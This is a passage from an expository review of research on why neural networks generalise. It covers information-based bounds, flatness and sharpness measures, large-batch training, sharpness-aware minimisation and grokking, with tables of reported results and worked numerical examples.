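There have been two main replies. In 2024, Ziqiao Wang and Yongyi Mao added a stability condition to the conditional bounds, which deals with the counterexamples of Haghifam and colleagues. Peng and colleagues instead use their shift, comparing the trained weights, for each training example, with the average result of training when that example is redrawn and the others stay fixed. This average does not depend on the original example, so the information term is exactly zero. If the loss changes by at most L per unit distance in weight space, the generalisation gap is at most 2L times the average distance between the trained weights and these averages.

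In the example above, L is 1 and the distance is about 0.01, so the bound is 0.02, while the true gap is 0.01. For gradient descent on the convex problems, the argument gives the 1/√N rate, which the standard information bounds do not.

Peng and colleagues conclude that accurate learners may memorise a lot but can lie very close to learners that memorise little. This resembles the case for flat minima, in which noisy weights near the trained ones hold less information and have nearly the same loss. But their argument measures how far the weights move when one example changes, which makes it a stability argument, and the mutual information no longer appears in it. They also propose a new information measure that shrinks with the error for accurate learners in general. They describe that result as partial and preliminary, since it requires the training error to approach its minimum.

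## Tests of whether flat minima generalise better

Rescaling can make any good solution sharp, so flatness can at most indicate low test error among networks trained in similar ways. In most tests of this, researchers change a training setting, such as the batch size, and check whether flatness and test error are correlated. A few researchers have changed flatness directly by training networks towards or away from flat regions. Hardly any researchers in either group also computed the information in the weights.

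### Large batches

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained each of six networks five times at each of two batch sizes, 256 examples and a tenth of the training set. They measured a version of ε-sharpness in which each weight wᵢ may move by at most 0.001(|wᵢ| + 1). The score is the largest resulting rise in the average loss, as a percentage of one plus the loss before the weights move. When that starting loss is near zero, a score of 205 means a rise of about 2 nats per example.

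| Network and data | Test accuracy (%), small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 / 97.81 | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02 / 59.45 | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 / 77.26 | 28.6 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 / 87.26 | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 / 46.45 | 29.9 / 259 |
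| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 / 57.81 | 12.8 / 422 |

Training with large batches produced sharper and less accurate networks in all six cases. But the rise in sharpness did not predict how much accuracy fell. On MNIST, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.22 percentage points, while in the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.13 percentage points.

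Keskar and colleagues varied the batch size, not the sharpness, so something else that depends on batch size may have lowered accuracy. One candidate is the number of updates, since one pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 and 10 with the large batches. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites work that attributes the accuracy gap to too few updates and closes it by adjusting their number. Keskar and colleagues also narrowed the gap with data augmentation and adversarial training, but the solutions stayed relatively sharp.

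*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017) did not compute the information in the weights, which may not follow its sharpness score. The loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5% of the directions, whereas the information depends on all of them. Small batches also produced weights further from the starting point, as *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes. If the prior is centred at the initial weights, this extra distance increases the information.

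### Rankings of thousands of networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* covers many more settings. Its main analysis uses 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, one for every combination of seven settings with three values for each: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01 per example, so that differences in training loss could not explain differences in test error.

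The study compares rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share that they order differently. A second score, Ψ, averages τ over groups of networks that differ in only one setting. The table shows how well several measures rank networks by generalisation gap.

| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, perturbation scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
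| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| True gap plus random error of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

A τ of 0.484 means the measure orders about 74% of pairs correctly. On Ψ, the best sharpness measure did slightly better than the true generalisation gap with noise of two percentage points added.

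The PAC-Bayes bound, which compares the size of the weights with the noise they tolerate, is also an information measure. Ranking networks by noise tolerance alone made no significant difference to how well the measure predicted generalisation. Networks that had moved further from their initial weights tended to generalise better, which is the opposite of the expected relationship. In this study, then, flatness, measured as noise tolerance, was the part of the information measure that predicted generalisation, and adding the rest did not help.

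These averages hide failures. When only the dropout rate changed, the worst-case sharpness bound had a τ of −0.359, so the sharper networks tended to have the smaller gaps. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore scored each measure by its worst case instead of its average. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every measure always mispredicted how some change of settings would affect the gap. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. The effects of width and depth were hard to predict with any of them, although some PAC-Bayes measures were right in a large fraction of those cases.

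In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) found that the PAC-Bayes measure for a ResNet-50 took nearly the same value on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed widely. The probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set did order the three datasets correctly. The negative logarithm of this probability is the volume-based measure of information, which covers all minima together. Zhang and Louis computed the probability with a Gaussian process, an approximation to very wide networks, so it depends only on the architecture and the data, not on which trained network is being assessed.

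They also examined the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds, which compress the network first. The KL divergence stayed almost constant as the training set grew, which they count as a failure. Achille and Soatto's theory suggests this is less serious, because information about the underlying rule should stop growing, or grow only slowly, once the network has learned the rule. A more damaging finding is that the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error as data were added. The bounds are tight mainly because of that error, not because the KL divergence is informative.

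### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020. It trains for flatness directly by minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights.

On a quadratic loss, this highest value exceeds the loss at the minimum by ½ρ²h, where h is the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Gaussian noise of about the same length, with variance ρ²/k on each of k weights, raises the expected loss by ½ρ² tr(H)/k. The average eigenvalue cannot exceed the largest, so SAM's objective is an upper bound on the expected loss under that noise. With ρ = 0.1, the highest loss in the valley from the earlier examples is 0.50 above the minimum, and the expected loss under noise is 0.25 above it. Both rises are 0.05 for the bowl.

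With noise of fixed width and a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the information penalty reduces to weight decay, so SAM with weight decay resembles variational training. Thomas Möllenhoff and Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan made this connection precise by replacing the expected negative loss in the Bayesian objective with its best convex lower bound, which recovers SAM. When the noise width is fixed, a flatter minimum lowers the expected loss but leaves the information penalty unchanged.

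Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared SAM with AdamW and measured flatness as the volume of the region around the solution where the average training loss stays below 0.1. SAM's solutions had larger volumes and slightly higher test accuracy. On MNIST, SAM reached 97.8% and AdamW 97.7% when trained on all 60,000 images, and 67.8% and 67.5% when trained on 60. Using SAM is an intervention, but it changes the whole path of training, so the accuracy gain does not show that flatness caused it.

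### Weak correlations and flat solutions that memorise

Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the correlation between sharpness and test error on larger models in 2023, mostly Transformers, using sharpness measures that adjust for the scale of the weights. Their experiments included training on ImageNet from scratch and fine-tuning pretrained image and language models. Sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error. In several cases, the sharper networks made fewer errors on data unlike the training data.

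In the same year, Kaiyue Wen, Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma showed that even the flattest solution can fail to generalise. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, describe the setting as a one-hidden-layer network with biases, learning the XOR problem from inputs in which each coordinate is 1 or −1.

A small example shows how this happens. Each input has 99 coordinates, and its label is the product of the first two. The loss is half the mean squared error, and the network fits every label exactly, so the trace of the Hessian is the average squared gradient of the output. A ReLU unit that is active on an example, with value z and outgoing weight a, adds z² + 100a² to the squared gradient. The products az must add up to 1 or −1, so the total for each example is at least 20. One active unit with z² = 10 and a² = 0.1 gives exactly 20.

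Two very different networks reach this minimum:

- The first has four units, one for each combination of the first two coordinates. It predicts every new label correctly.
- The second has one unit per training example, with a threshold so high that only that example activates it. Such thresholds exist because every input is a corner of a cube. This network outputs zero for every new input.

The trace is 20 for both networks, but the information in their weights differs. With 10,000 training examples, the memorising network has 10,000 directions with curvature 20 in the summed loss. The Gaussian formula with λ = β = 1, without the term for the size of the weights, gives about 10,500 nats for these directions. The other network has only 392 curved directions, which give about 900 nats. The omitted term is also much larger for the memorising network. In this example the network that generalises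 has less information in its weights, but not a lower trace.

### Minima from larger training sets

Fan and colleagues asked whether flatness explains why more data helps. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes, then measured the flatness of every solution using the training loss on one small subset. To do this, they moved the weights in 500 random directions until the loss passed a threshold.

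Solutions trained on more data had smaller volumes and much better test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks reached 19.7% with 50 images and 52.8% with 50,000, and the gain on MNIST was similar. Adding images with wrong labels also led to smaller volumes, but those networks generalised worse, so a small volume alone does not show that a network generalises well.

This contradicts the claim that flatter solutions always generalise better, but it fits the bottleneck objective. Guessing the labels of 60 images in ten classes costs 60 × 2.30 = 138 nats. At β = 1, the objective therefore doesn't justify storing much more than 138 nats in the weights to fit those labels, however well the resulting network would classify new digits. A more detailed solution is justified only if there is more data.

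Fan and colleagues did not compute a KL divergence, but under a uniform prior the code length of a solution is minus the log of its volume, up to a constant. For the fully connected MNIST networks, each measured on its own training set, the distance the weights could move shrank as the dataset size to the power −0.18. A thousandfold increase in data therefore cuts that distance to 28% of its original value, which adds about 1.3 nats per weight to the code length. The estimate is rough, because in so many dimensions the longest of the 500 distances largely determines the volume.

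With the training set held fixed, the usual pattern returned, and small batches gave larger volumes along with better accuracy.

### Grokking, and training away from flatness

In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and begins to generalise only much later, so researchers can check which properties change with generalisation and which change earlier. Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 training passes, test accuracy rose sharply while the volume of the minimum shrank steadily. They cite compression experiments in which complexity fell during grokking, so a solution can become sharper by volume and still have a shorter description.

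Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer Transformer on modular arithmetic and measured its relative flatness, which is the curvature of the loss in the last layer weighted by products of that layer's weights. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp solution. The value stayed high during memorisation and dropped when generalisation began. Neural collapse, in which the activations for each class gather around a single point, had already begun during memorisation.

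The two results need not conflict, because one concerns the volume around all the weights and the other concerns the curvature of one layer in a different architecture.

Han and colleagues then added rewards to the training loss. Rewarding loose clusters in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 suppressed neural collapse and left accuracy unchanged. Rewarding sharpness lowered validation accuracy from 78% to about 60% on CIFAR-10, and from 43% to about 38% for a vision Transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When they removed the sharpness reward partway through training, accuracy recovered and relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10.

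Of these studies, this one intervenes on flatness most directly, but it also changes other things. With cross-entropy loss, the curvature of the last layer contains the factor p(1 − p) for each predicted probability p, so rewarding sharpness also rewards uncertain predictions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the loss. The recovery also relied on standard regularisation, which they applied after removing the reward. They add that training towards flatter minima does not improve generalisation much, possibly because SGD already finds flat ones.

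Because of the same factor p(1 − p), relative flatness can fall for reasons unrelated to learning. Han and colleagues prove that, under neural collapse, relative flatness is below a bound that shrinks exponentially with the scale of the last layer's weights. For ten classes and class centres at distance 1 from their mean, a scale of 10 gives a bound of 1.5, and a scale of 20 gives 0.00009. Doubling the scale makes the network more confident but does not change which class it predicts. A network that has memorised wrong labels could also lower its relative flatness this way. Han and colleagues say that flatness predicts generalisation only if the training activations are representative of new data. They did not measure the information in the weights.

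### A last-layer measure for convolutional networks

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derived an exact formula for last-layer curvature in networks that average their activations over the image before classifying it. For each input, the trace of the last-layer Hessian is the squared length of the averaged activations times Σ p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the predicted probability of each class.

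The new flatness measure weights each class's term by the squared length of its weight vector. It omits the products between different classes that the original definition of relative flatness includes. As a result, adding the same vector to every class's weights can change the new measure but not the original, even though all predictions stay the same. For example, with two classes at probability 0.5 each, an activation of 1, and weights 1 and −1, the original measure is 1 and the new one is 0.5. After adding 10 to both weights, the original is still 1, but the new one is 50.5.

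Across 84 versions of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes, the rank correlation between the measure and the generalisation gap was 0.76. It was 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16. Part of the ResNet result may reflect the choice of optimiser, since SGD gave both lower values of the measure and smaller gaps than AdamW.

Data augmentation reverses the relation, as the averages over 20 runs show:

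| Augmentation | Test accuracy (%) | Generalisation gap | Flatness measure (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 0.265 | 2.51 |
| Cropping and mirroring | 82.1 | 0.179 | 4.33 |
| AutoAugment | 82.2 | 0.178 | 4.69 |
| Mixup | 80.6 | 0.194 | 5.04 |

Within each row, sharper networks tended to have larger gaps, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. Between rows, every kind of augmentation made the networks sharper and narrowed the gap.

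Taleghani and colleagues also proposed stopping training once flatness settles. Runs with this rule reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for runs stopped when the validation loss stopped improving. However, the flatness rule did not trigger in any of the 40 runs, so the comparison is between training for 100 passes through the data and training for 40 passes. None of these experiments measured information in the weights, and all are correlational.

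### When the flattest solution does generalise

Vardhan and colleagues looked for conditions under which flatness guarantees generalisation. In their multi-index model, the inputs are Gaussian and the label depends on only a few directions of the input. The network has one hidden layer, at least as many units as examples, and an activation function such as ReLU. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian after rescaling each unit to minimise that trace. This rescaling answers the simplest form of Dinh and colleagues' objection.

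For ReLU units with incoming weight vectors of length 1, this lowest trace is roughly √d Σ|aⱼ|, where d is the number of input coordinates and aⱼ are the outgoing weights. Units that point away from the relevant directions need larger outgoing weights to fit the labels. Vardhan and colleagues prove that the trace of a network with such units is at least about √N times the minimum for N examples, or 100 times for 10,000 examples. They also prove that if a network fits the data exactly and its trace is within a constant factor of the minimum, its test loss shrinks as N grows.

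The second theorem requires nearly noiseless labels. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, the noise's standard deviation must be below roughly 0.00007, for labels of size about 1. A network that fits noisy labels exactly has to memorise the noise, and under this condition there is very little of it.

Vardhan and colleagues argue that the memorising solution of Wen, Li and Ma depends on inputs with discrete coordinates and does not arise for Gaussian inputs when there are as many examples as coordinates. However, that few random points are always corners of their own convex hull, so if units have biases, a separate unit can respond to each example alone. The resulting network also has the lowest possible trace and outputs zero for almost every new input. The proof that links a low trace to small outgoing weights excludes this network by assuming that every unit's activation varies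 substantially over random inputs. The guarantee therefore holds for networks whose units respond to many inputs, but not for every flattest solution.

They drew the incoming weights at random, with a set degree of alignment to the relevant directions, and computed the outgoing weights that minimise the trace. The flattest solution generalised in every case except when a ReLU network learned a label that depends on a single direction. They did not use gradient descent, so these experiments do not test whether ordinary training finds the flattest solutions.
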